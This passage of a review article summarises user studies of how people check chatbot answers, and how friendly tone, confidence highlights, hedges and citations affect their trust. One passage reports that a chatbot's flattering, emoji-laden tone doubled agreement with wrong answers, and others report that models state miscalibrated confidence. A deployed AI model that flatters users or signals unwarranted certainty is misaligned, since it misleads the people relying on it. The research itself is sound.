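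Checking was largely a personal habit. On all six questions, the same 82 participants opened at least one page that was not an AI tool. Another 63 never did, and the remaining 54 did so on only some questions. But when the researchers asked how they had decided what to trust, 115 participants described checking only under certain conditions, so many people may check less selectively than they think.

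Participants were also no more likely to check an answer by opening a non-AI page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The strongest predictor of checking was general trust in chatbots, and more trusting participants checked much less. Participants also checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this impression was a poor guide to whether the chatbot was wrong. Higher difficulty ratings were associated with less agreement with the chatbot, about as strongly when it was right as when it was wrong. Participants gave these ratings after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided that the chatbot was wrong.

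People who said they were more familiar with a topic agreed more with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. People who knew more terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" did no more checking than others, but were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found, though other differences between them and the rest could also explain the result.

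Overall, with other factors held constant, the odds that participants would agree with the chatbot were about three times higher when it was right than when it was wrong. However, they had sources to consult, so this result includes whatever they learned from checking and does not measure their unaided judgement.

The number of non-AI pages participants visited did not predict their accuracy. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. Participants had seen the chatbot's answer before they began to search, and they tended to treat one source that agreed with it as enough confirmation. Many said they looked for agreement between sources.

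The choice of questions may also explain the result. The researchers deliberately picked topics on which online sources conflict, and for each question they gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from search results. One question asked which South American country has the greatest plant diversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela. A Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, so someone who searched could easily have found support for the error. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, *d*, the chance that checking reveals a false claim, is therefore low for such questions. It should be much higher for the date of a famous war, since any encyclopedia gives 241 BCE. The result therefore does not show that web search is useless for checking ordinary facts.

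Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, as an alternative way to check answers, but their data only weakly support this. People who used such tools more in general were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used them more than usual. The link was also clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, using other AI tools made no significant difference. A second AI may mostly have reassured people about answers that were already correct, as Goldman's analysis of second opinions would predict if AI systems tend to make the same mistakes.

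The sample probably understates overreliance. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the browser extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This sensibly removes careless participants, but it also removes people who simply trust the chatbot.

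Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a friendly tone affects judgement. Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the friendly chatbot, though people's accuracy on those questions did not fall significantly. The estimated effect on agreement was almost as large for right answers but narrowly missed significance. The researchers emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the simpler reading is that a friendly tone makes people agree more in general. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained their decisions.

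McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports a similar effect with false information. In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, a more conversational chatbot made people less sceptical, even of information that the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". A friendly tone is the same in every sentence of a reply, so it can raise or lower trust in the whole reply but cannot help a reader find the false claim. It is also hard to avoid, since participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth on average.

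## Experiments with confidence marks inside the answer

A *confidence display* is a number, bar or colour that shows how likely an answer, or a part of it, is to be right. Unlike a friendly tone, it can differ from one claim to the next. Such displays are promising because, as Steyvers and colleagues found, a model can have information about its own errors that readers lack.

In experiments, confidence marks inside an answer often changed how much people trusted the answer, agreed with it or checked it. The marks clearly improved people's decisions in only one experiment, where the researchers had arranged for the errors to be marked as low confidence.

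### How a system scores its own claims

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. The simplest score uses the probability of the token it picked. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these probabilities into a score for each word:

uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

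Suppose a model writes "uncertainty" as three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80%. Their geometric mean is 71%, so the word's uncertainty is 29%.

A word can be improbable without being false, because its probability depends on the wording as well as the facts. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that writes "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." The date is wrong and should be 1903. The word "physicist" is correct but gets a middling score, because the model could also have written "chemist" or "scientist", and the probability is split among these correct words. A false word can also be very probable, for example if the mistake is common in the text the model learned from. This method works better for dates and measurements than for most words, because there are fewer correct ways to write them.

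Another method is to ask the model to rate its confidence, from 0% to 100%, in a whole answer or in each claim. This takes few resources and is easy to understand, but models tend to be overconfident. When Zhang and colleagues asked a small open model whether its claims were true, it answered "True" for 93.8% of them, but human annotators judged 18.6% of a sample of its claims false.

It is also possible to compare several answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues had the model write a main answer and then 20 more, with some randomness. They used a language model to split the main answer into claims and to note whether each of the 20 other answers supported a claim, contradicted it or did not mention it:

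uncertainty of a claim = contradicting answers ÷ (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

Suppose the main answer gives 243 BCE as the end of the First Punic War. If 12 of the other answers give 241, 5 give 243 and 3 give no date, the claim scores 12 ÷ 17, or about 71%.

Repeated sampling misses errors that the model makes every time. If all 20 answers give the same false date, 243 BCE, the uncertainty is 0 and the date appears as reliable as any claim can. Annotators judged 5.8% of the claims with the lowest uncertainty to be false, compared with 87.6% of those with the highest.

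Writing 20 extra answers is slow and expensive, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small program, SpanUQ, to predict this score from the model's internal activity during a single answer. They then set aside the 20% of claims with the highest uncertainty and measured how many of the remaining claims the annotators judged false. They did the same with other scores. The last two columns of the table are based on their results.

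| Score | False claims among the remaining 80% | False claims among the 20% set aside | Share of all false claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 10.5% | 51% | 55% |
| Token probabilities, for each claim | 15.2% | 32% | 35% |
| Agreement across ten samples, for the whole answer | 16.1% | 29% | 31% |
| Model's stated confidence, for the whole answer | 16.4% | 27% | 29% |
| Random choice | 18.6% | 19% | 20% |

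The two whole-answer scores gave every claim in an answer the same number, so they could help identify bad answers but not the bad claims within them.

### What a reader can learn from a highlight

Suppose that 5% of an AI's claims are false, and that a system highlights 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. This is slightly better than SpanUQ did in the table, where it caught 55% of the false claims and flagged 12% of the true ones. In 1,000 claims, the reader would see:

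| | False claims | True claims | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| Not highlighted | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

A highlighted claim is about ten times as likely to be false as an unhighlighted one, so the highlights are a good guide to what to check first. But about three in four highlighted claims are true, so a highlight alone is not a good reason to reject a claim. The highlights also miss 40% of the errors.

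How useful the highlights are depends on the stakes. The student making revision notes, for whom a check was worthwhile above a 16.7% chance of error, should check the 125 highlighted claims, but would have no reason to check any if none were highlighted. The museum writer, whose threshold was 0.6%, should still check all 1,000 claims, because even the unhighlighted ones are false 2.3% of the time.

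The main danger is that readers will treat text without a highlight as already checked. Suppose that looking up a false claim exposes it 90% of the time. A reader who checks only the highlighted claims then misses 23 of the 50 false ones. This is an improvement for someone who used to check nothing and missed all 50. But someone who used to check everything missed only 5, so they now miss more false claims, though they also make 875 fewer checks.

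As models improve, a larger share of the highlights will be false alarms unless the scores improve too. If only 1% of claims are false and the system works as before, 5.7% of the highlighted claims are false. A reader who checks ten of them will usually find no errors, and may reasonably stop checking.

### Marks on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether the size of the marked unit matters. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Four of the answers were wrong. Almost all participants had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. They could open links in the answer or search Google before deciding.

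Everyone saw the same answers, but the confidence marks varied by group. One group of 48 saw no marks. Another saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities, and could hover over a word for the exact figure or hide the lighter shading. A third group saw a diagram linking the main claim to the arguments for and against it, with the model's stated uncertainty beside each. The last group saw a single bar for the whole answer, also based on the model's stated uncertainty.

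The figures below come from the paper's text and differ slightly from those in its table. A dagger (†) marks a significant difference from the group without marks, and a dash means the text gives no figure.

| | No marks | Words | Reasoning steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0%† | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
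| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | – | 31.8%† | – |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | – | 24.7%† | – |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96† | 4.09† |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |

Accuracy did not improve with any kind of mark. The group without marks had the highest score, though the differences were not significant.

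Word marks increased agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have made people more willing to accept answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, possibly because most words in a fluent answer are probable, so most of the text has little or no shading and looks safe. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

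People who saw marks on the reasoning steps checked less but did not agree with the AI more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources. They opened links and searched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while the group without marks showed no significant difference of this kind. This more selective checking did not lead to more correct answers, perhaps because the questions were hard even for people who looked things up. One participant reported careful web searches and great confidence but got half of the questions right.

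The experiment can't show the effect of the size of the marks alone, because the groups also differed in how the researchers calculated and displayed the scores. The researchers left the model's overconfidence uncorrected so that the scores would resemble those of real systems. They also chose a sample size that could detect effects about as large as a rise in accuracy from 66% to 80%, so they could easily have missed a gain of a few points. Participants gave only a yes or a no to each answer, even though it contained many claims, so some may have recognised a false detail without changing their decision.

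### Colours that people like and trust

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more favourable response to marks. In two experiments, 208 IBM employees saw answers that mixed true and false claims. The first experiment used an answer about Beyoncé's films that was roughly half wrong, shown beside a source text that participants were told to treat as accurate. The second used a medical question and a question about human resources.

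Participants first rated a plain version and then six marked ones. Each of the six marked either single terms or whole phrases, by colouring all of the text from red to green, colouring only the doubtful parts, or adding a number to each part.

Colouring every phrase was the most popular design. On a scale from 1 to 7, it raised average trust in the AI from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. Participants also rated the answer easier to check, but the increase was significant only in the first experiment (from 4.29 to 4.74). Putting a number on each individual term lowered the rating for ease of checking from 4.81 to 3.57 in the second experiment, which had more terms to mark.

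These ratings do not prove better judgement, because participants never had to say which claims were true. The scores were also close to ideal. The researchers set them by hand in the first experiment, and in the second they calculated them by comparing the flawed answer with a correct version, which a real system would not have. Everyone saw the plain version first, so some of the improvement in ease may have come from rereading the same text.

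Trust can reasonably rise even when half of an answer is false, because the question was about the AI system, and one that accurately flags its own errors deserves more trust than one that leaves them unmarked. Do and colleagues also found that people who had thought the plain answer accurate trusted the AI less after seeing the marks, while the others trusted it more. They take this as a sign that marks can calibrate trust. However, the first group had only 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other, and people who start with unusually high ratings tend to give more average ones the next time, with or without marks.

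### Marks that lead people to the error

Confidence marks improved decisions in an experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars using a search tool built on GPT-3, which is much older than current models. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. An answer could therefore contain several measurements, and one wrong number could reverse the choice.

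Some participants saw plain text. Others saw numbers with a token probability of 50% or less in red, and some of those participants also saw the more probable numbers in green. The first two choices were routine, but in the third, the tool's first reply often contained an error.

On the third choice, 26% of people who saw plain text picked the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red numbers and 58% of those who saw red and green. Accuracy on the routine choices was high in every group.

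The coloured numbers helped because they led people to ask the tool again. Among participants whose first query asked for the full comparison, 5 of 24 with colours asked a useful follow-up question on the second choice, when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, when it was wrong. With plain text, only 2 of 19 did so on each of the two choices, although all 19 had also received a wrong answer on the third. So people with colours checked more when there was an error to find, though about half still did not check.

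The conditions strongly favoured the colours. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first query on the third choice. Errors therefore tended to come with low probabilities, and asking again was enough to get the right figures. In terms of the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, the chance of error (p) was much higher for red numbers than for green ones, and a check was very likely to expose the error (d) and took only one more query (c). A patient who looks up a doubtful medical claim rarely has all three advantages.

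In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested marks on longer answers with errors scattered through them. They first watched 12 people read such answers and found that exact dates, numbers and names often made the readers suspicious. They then built U-Lens, which ranks the doubtful points in an answer, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. To score most of these points, they trained a program on 7,059 labelled pieces of AI text about people, events and scientific topics.

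In the main experiment, 18 people prepared AI-written background material on these kinds of subjects for a teammate. They could check only five points in each text. Each person used U-Lens for one text and a simpler display for another, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on text that had no error when they had the sentence labels, and 0.13 when they had U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in an average of 22 minutes instead of 29. They correctly judged 72.5% of the points they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not significant. Readers can fail to recognise a real error even when a display points to it and the relevant Wikipedia page is one click away. Nobody in the study worked without marks, so it cannot show whether either display is better than plain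 text.

In the interviews, thirteen participants said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. Participants differed in how they treated unmarked text. One said of errors in unmarked sentences, "there is no way I would verify that sentence", and another admitted to reading the unmarked parts less carefully. A third looked through them for problems that U-Lens might have missed. If doubtful claims were hidden instead of marked, readers would still have to decide how carefully to check the remaining text.

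### More caution without better judgement

People can become more careful without getting better at recognising errors. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was equally likely to be right or wrong.

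Some participants saw plain advice. For others, the researchers added a reminder to verify the information, highlighted improbable words, or removed the final answer so that participants had to work it out from the argument. The highlights were red for token probabilities below 37% and pink for 37% to 61%.

The table covers logic questions where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. A dagger again marks a significant difference from plain advice.

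| | Plain advice | Reminder | Highlights | No stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62%† | 63%† |

With highlights, people followed wrong advice 38% of the time instead of 56%. They also followed right advice less often, though that drop was not significant. If right and wrong advice were equally common in these cases, people would have made the correct choice 55% of the time with plain advice and 57% with highlights. In the bean task, highlights also reduced the share of people who fully adopted helpful advice, from 47% to 30%.

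The simple reminder was the only one of the three changes that significantly improved the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice on the logic questions, from 1.17 to 1.62. But this result comes from only two questions, and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio in the bean task. People may also learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

The highlights may have contained little information about which advice was wrong, because an improbable word in a paragraph of reasoning often reflects a choice of phrasing, and the researchers had made the model argue for wrong answers. Participants still seem to have taken the highlights as a bad sign, since they rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, people who saw highlights also gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the AI's advice than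 after making the right decision.

Another approach is to show readers several AI answers, so that they see the disagreement that a sampling score summarises. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI answers. Some answers correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany.

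Conflicting answers lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability. On three comprehension questions, people who read conflicting answers had average scores similar to those of people who read consistent ones. After adjusting for other differences, such as the share of correct answers each person saw, the researchers found that conflict improved comprehension, but the benefit was significant only for people who read two answers, not for those who read three.

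Lee and colleagues also counted how many people switched from their own first answer to the AI's. When people saw a single answer, or several that agreed, 36 of 38 switched to a right answer and 18 of 19 switched to a wrong one. When three answers were split two to one, 27 of 38 (71%) switched to a right majority and 11 of 16 (69%) to a wrong one. These groups are small, but the results suggest that conflicting answers made people less willing to follow the majority without making them better at telling when it was right. Almost everyone followed the AI when it was consistently wrong, which repeated sampling cannot detect.

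### Why the results conflict

One reason is the quality of the scores. Spatharioti and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues both used token probabilities, but only Spatharioti and colleagues arranged for low probabilities to coincide with errors. In the medical experiment, some participants noticed that the AI's stated certainty did not always match the quality of its answers. Relying more on poor scores would not have helped them. Developers can train models to give better scores, but these experiments cannot show how much that would help, because none compared realistic and ideal scores in the same display. That comparison would show whether bad results come from the scores or from how people use them.

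The tasks also gave people different ways to respond to a warning. The car shoppers could repeat a query, and the users of U-Lens could open Wikipedia. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to use outside sources, and Lee and colleagues did not let them search. In those two experiments, a warning could only make people think harder or trust the AI less. Their results are therefore weak evidence about marks meant to show readers what to look up.

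Finally, the researchers measured different outcomes. A fall in checking could mean that people stopped wasting effort or that they became careless, and a rise in trust is just as hard to interpret. None of these experiments reports how well readers separate true claims from false ones in an answer, with and without marks. Do and colleagues used suitable answers but collected only ratings. Mei and colleagues recorded judgements of individual points, but only the few that each participant chose to check.

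## Experiments with hedged and plain wording

A *hedge* is a phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". Hedges need no special display, and people already know from conversation roughly what they mean. In experiments, hedges usually made people less confident in an AI answer. They can also help people tell right answers from wrong ones if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Most of this evidence comes from hedges on a whole answer, which don't show which part is false.

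### Doubting an answer or one of its claims

A chatbot could open its reply about the First Punic War with "I'm not sure, but", which casts doubt on all eight claims in the reply. Or it could write that the war lasted "from 264 to perhaps 243 BCE", which marks only the end date as uncertain.

Suppose a reader would be 90% sure of every claim in the plain reply. The opening phrase lowers this to 70% for all eight claims. The word "perhaps" lowers it to 40% for the end date only.

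| | No hedge | Hedge on the whole answer | Hedge on the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the seven true claims | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence in the false claim | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Area under the curve (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Here, hedging the whole answer makes the reader's judgement slightly worse, because seven of the eight claims are true. Such a hedge, like a single confidence score, can help readers choose which answers to check, but not which claims within an answer to check.

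Hedging the wrong claim does harm. If the reply had "perhaps" before 264 instead, the reader would doubt a true date and trust the false one. The area would fall to 0.43 and the Brier score would rise to 0.15, both worse than with no hedge.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's information about its own errors reaches the reader. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other three. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false:

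model confidence = P("true") ÷ [P("true") + P("false")]

122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The other 179 read explanations that the models had been told to make sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The researchers assigned these levels without regard to the model's real confidence, then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match it. With GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations where the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that.

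| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (0 is best)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Area under the curve (1 is best)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
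| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Matched wording closed 35% to 65% of the gap in discrimination. It also closed about half the calibration gap for PaLM 2 and 71% for GPT-3.5. Readers of GPT-4o mini's matched answers were better calibrated than the model itself, which tended to be underconfident on the trivia questions.

These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the area was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, both still better than with ordinary explanations. On the other hand, nobody in the experiment used a model with reliable hedges. Participants saw "not sure" as often on good answers as on bad ones, and they might have paid more attention to hedges that had proved informative.

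Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, with a median of about 9 words. Confidence rose with each increase in length, but the area under the curve was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the briefest. This is a particular problem for partly correct answers because a longer answer usually makes more claims that could be false.

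Matched wording helped participants judge the model better, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants had only their own knowledge to use, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one.

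### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. One of these groups saw plain answers. In the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". The hedge was either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

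The figures below are estimates from the researchers' statistical models. A dagger (†) marks a significant difference from plain answers. The researchers did not report significance tests for the two rows that separate right from wrong AI answers.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%† | 77.6% | 58.4%† |
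| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8%† | 67.9% | 74.2%† |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Willingness to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91† | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points, almost to the level of people without AI. Random hedges could help because the AI was wrong so often that any reason to rely on it less was useful. About 93% of the people without AI said they had searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw plain AI answers.

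Kim and colleagues suggest that first-person hedges worked better because first-person messages engage people more, as earlier research on persuasion had found. Participants' comments suggest that the impersonal wording may also have mattered, since "It's not clear" could sound like a fact about medicine and give people no reason to think less of the AI. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%).

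But first-person hedges did not have the larger effect on the hedged answers themselves. Within each group, the researchers also compared hedged answers with plain ones:

| | First-person group: plain | First-person group: hedged | Impersonal group: plain | Impersonal group: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 79.5% | 73.4% | 84.7% | 70.9% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 92.9% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
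| Correct when the AI was wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The drop in agreement was significant only for impersonal hedges. The first-person group differed from the others in being more cautious about answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, this group got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the other two AI groups. First-person hedges seem to have lowered trust in the whole system, while impersonal hedges mostly affected trust in the answers that contained them. Impersonal hedges could therefore be better with a model that is usually right and hedges its weakest answers. The ranking of the two kinds of hedge is also uncertain, because the two hedged groups differed significantly only in their willingness to use the system.

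Hedges had a cost when the AI was right. An impersonal hedge on a right answer reduced people's accuracy from about 95% to 83%, and a first-person hedge reduced it from about 93% to 89%. A hedge therefore improves accuracy overall only if

share of hedged answers that are wrong > loss when right ÷ (loss when right + gain when wrong)

With the figures above, this threshold is 11.7 ÷ (11.7 + 15.2), or about 43%, for impersonal hedges and roughly 30% for first-person ones. Both estimates are rough and would differ for other questions and readers. Still, a chatbot that is right 95% of the time and hedges at random would probably make its users less accurate. To help them, it would have to hedge only on answers with a substantial chance of being wrong.

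### What "very likely" means to people and models

Hedges also have to mean roughly the same thing to the reader as they do in the model's answers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people assign widely varying numbers to such phrases. But people's interpretations of five of them ("very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely") overlap enough for the phrases to serve as standard scales in medicine and intelligence work.

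*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured the share of people who would rely on an answer after seeing how it began. Only 4% relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", while 88% relied on "I'm sure it's". The share also varied between similar phrases, from 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" to 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". A model that switches between these phrases only for variety could change how much people trust it, even though the switch carries no information.

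*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier psychological studies into a list of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. The researchers then had models use such phrases while answering questions, and calculated the number for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, these numbers were often far from the human ratings.

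| Phrase | Average human reading | Value that best fits GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92.0% | 67.7% |
| "very likely" | 85.3% | 35.5% |
| "sure" | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| "likely" | 65.5% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63.0% | 71.0% |

Judging by the fitted values, GPT-4o was right more often when it said "I think" than when it said "very likely", although most people would trust "very likely" more. The values describe how often the phrases accompanied right answers, not how GPT-4o interprets them. Some probably rest on very few examples, since 0% for "likely" is implausible as a general rule, and "can" and "reasonable to assume" have exactly the same value as "very likely".

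The models' hedges were still somewhat informative. Duan and colleagues scored them by how people interpreted them on average, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of maths problems, where relying on its hedges would have been worse than guessing (the area under the curve was 0.41, and chance is 0.5).

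Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested newer models. They had people rate how confident hedged sentences sounded, then trained a small program to predict such ratings for the models' answers. On two sets of factual questions, the wording of GPT-5 mini's ordinary answers gave areas of only 0.54 and 0.57. Telling the model to hedge when uncertain raised these to 0.60 and 0.67, and asking it for a numerical confidence instead gave 0.74 and 0.79. So the model could provide much more information about its errors than its usual wording conveyed.

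Human readers would probably get less from these hedges than the program did. Tao and colleagues kept only about a quarter of their 50,000 ratings, discarding those too far from the average of their most reliable raters. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others may reflect differences in how people understand the same sentence. A developer can choose phrases by how people interpret them on average, as *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does, but some readers will interpret them differently.

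### The same doubt in different languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, compared how bilingual people respond to hedges in their two languages. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Each participant made 30 of these choices in each language.

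The researchers multiplied the share of people who relied on confident openings by the share of confidently worded answers that were wrong. They took the second share from a separate test in which they told GPT-4o to express its confidence while answering exam questions.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o wrong despite confident wording | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
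| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The estimate assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. Participants never saw the answers, so they could not notice if one was implausible. The risk also applies only to confidently worded answers, and 59% of GPT-4o's phrases in Japanese expressed weak confidence.

Those extra hedges were less protective because the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged opening in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a hedge is weaker evidence of real doubt. Readers of any language could also come to discount hedges from a chatbot that hedges almost everything.

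People tend to rely on answers that express no level of confidence at least as much as on confident ones. Rathi and colleagues note that earlier work found the same pattern. If only some claims in an answer are hedged, the others may therefore seem safe to trust.

### Doubt about one statement in a long answer

In all of these reader experiments, the hedges applied to the whole answer, so the experiments can't show whether people would notice a hedge on one claim and doubt only that claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) comes closest to testing this, although its doubtful statement came from the user, not the AI.

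The researchers wrote requests that mention a false statement as if it were true, such as one from a student who is preparing for an exam and asks for search terms. Across seven models and five languages, 65.3% of replies to such requests for information challenged the statement in some way. The replies averaged 46.7 lines, and the challenge usually took up only two or three. In 29.4% of replies, the challenge was also mixed with praise or agreement.

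The researchers then showed replies to 300 people, 100 each in English, German and Chinese. Each person read five replies of one kind. Some replies explicitly called the statement false, some challenged it indirectly (for example, by calling it an oversimplification), some agreed before challenging it indirectly, and some only agreed. Participants' main task was to pick the three best search terms from each reply, not to check the statement. They also rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading.

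| Final ratings that called the false statement inaccurate | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| After an indirect challenge | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| After an explicit correction | 46.7% | 43.8% |

In both languages, only explicit corrections reliably made people rate the statement as less accurate. Even then, people judged it inaccurate in fewer than half of the final ratings. The position of the relevant phrases is unlikely to be the main reason, because the researchers had selected replies in which those phrases began in the first fifth of the text.

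Clearer wording may not explain the whole difference. The explicit replies contained several corrections and the indirect ones at most two lines of doubt, so readers of the explicit replies also had more chances to notice. The replies came from real models and also differed in other ways.

Unlike the other groups, Chinese speakers significantly lowered their ratings only after replies that agreed first and then challenged the statement indirectly. Explicit corrections had no reliable effect. Chinese readers may be more used to indirect criticism, but this group was also more educated than the others and saw a partly different set of statements. With only about 25 people for each kind of reply, the result could also be due to chance. It is a reason to test wording separately in each language, but it doesn't show that indirect corrections work better in Chinese.

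A hedge such as "perhaps 243 BCE" has the advantage over these corrections of appearing right beside the claim it concerns. But it is shorter and milder than most of them, and someone reading for another purpose could easily miss it. The study therefore gives some reason to prefer a plain statement, such as "I am not sure of the end date", to a single cautious word.

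## Experiments with citations, source passages and explanations

A citation can make an answer look better supported even if the reader never opens it, while a reader who does open it may find evidence that confirms or refutes the claim. Suppose the reply about the First Punic War ended with a link to an encyclopedia article. A reader who noticed the link but did not open it might trust all eight claims a little more, including the wrong date. A reader who opened it and found "241 BCE" could correct the date.

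In experiments, citations slightly raised people's trust in answers, though most people did not look at the sources. People who could see relevant evidence judged answers more accurately. AI-written explanations saved time but often made wrong answers harder to reject.

### Citations that people do not open

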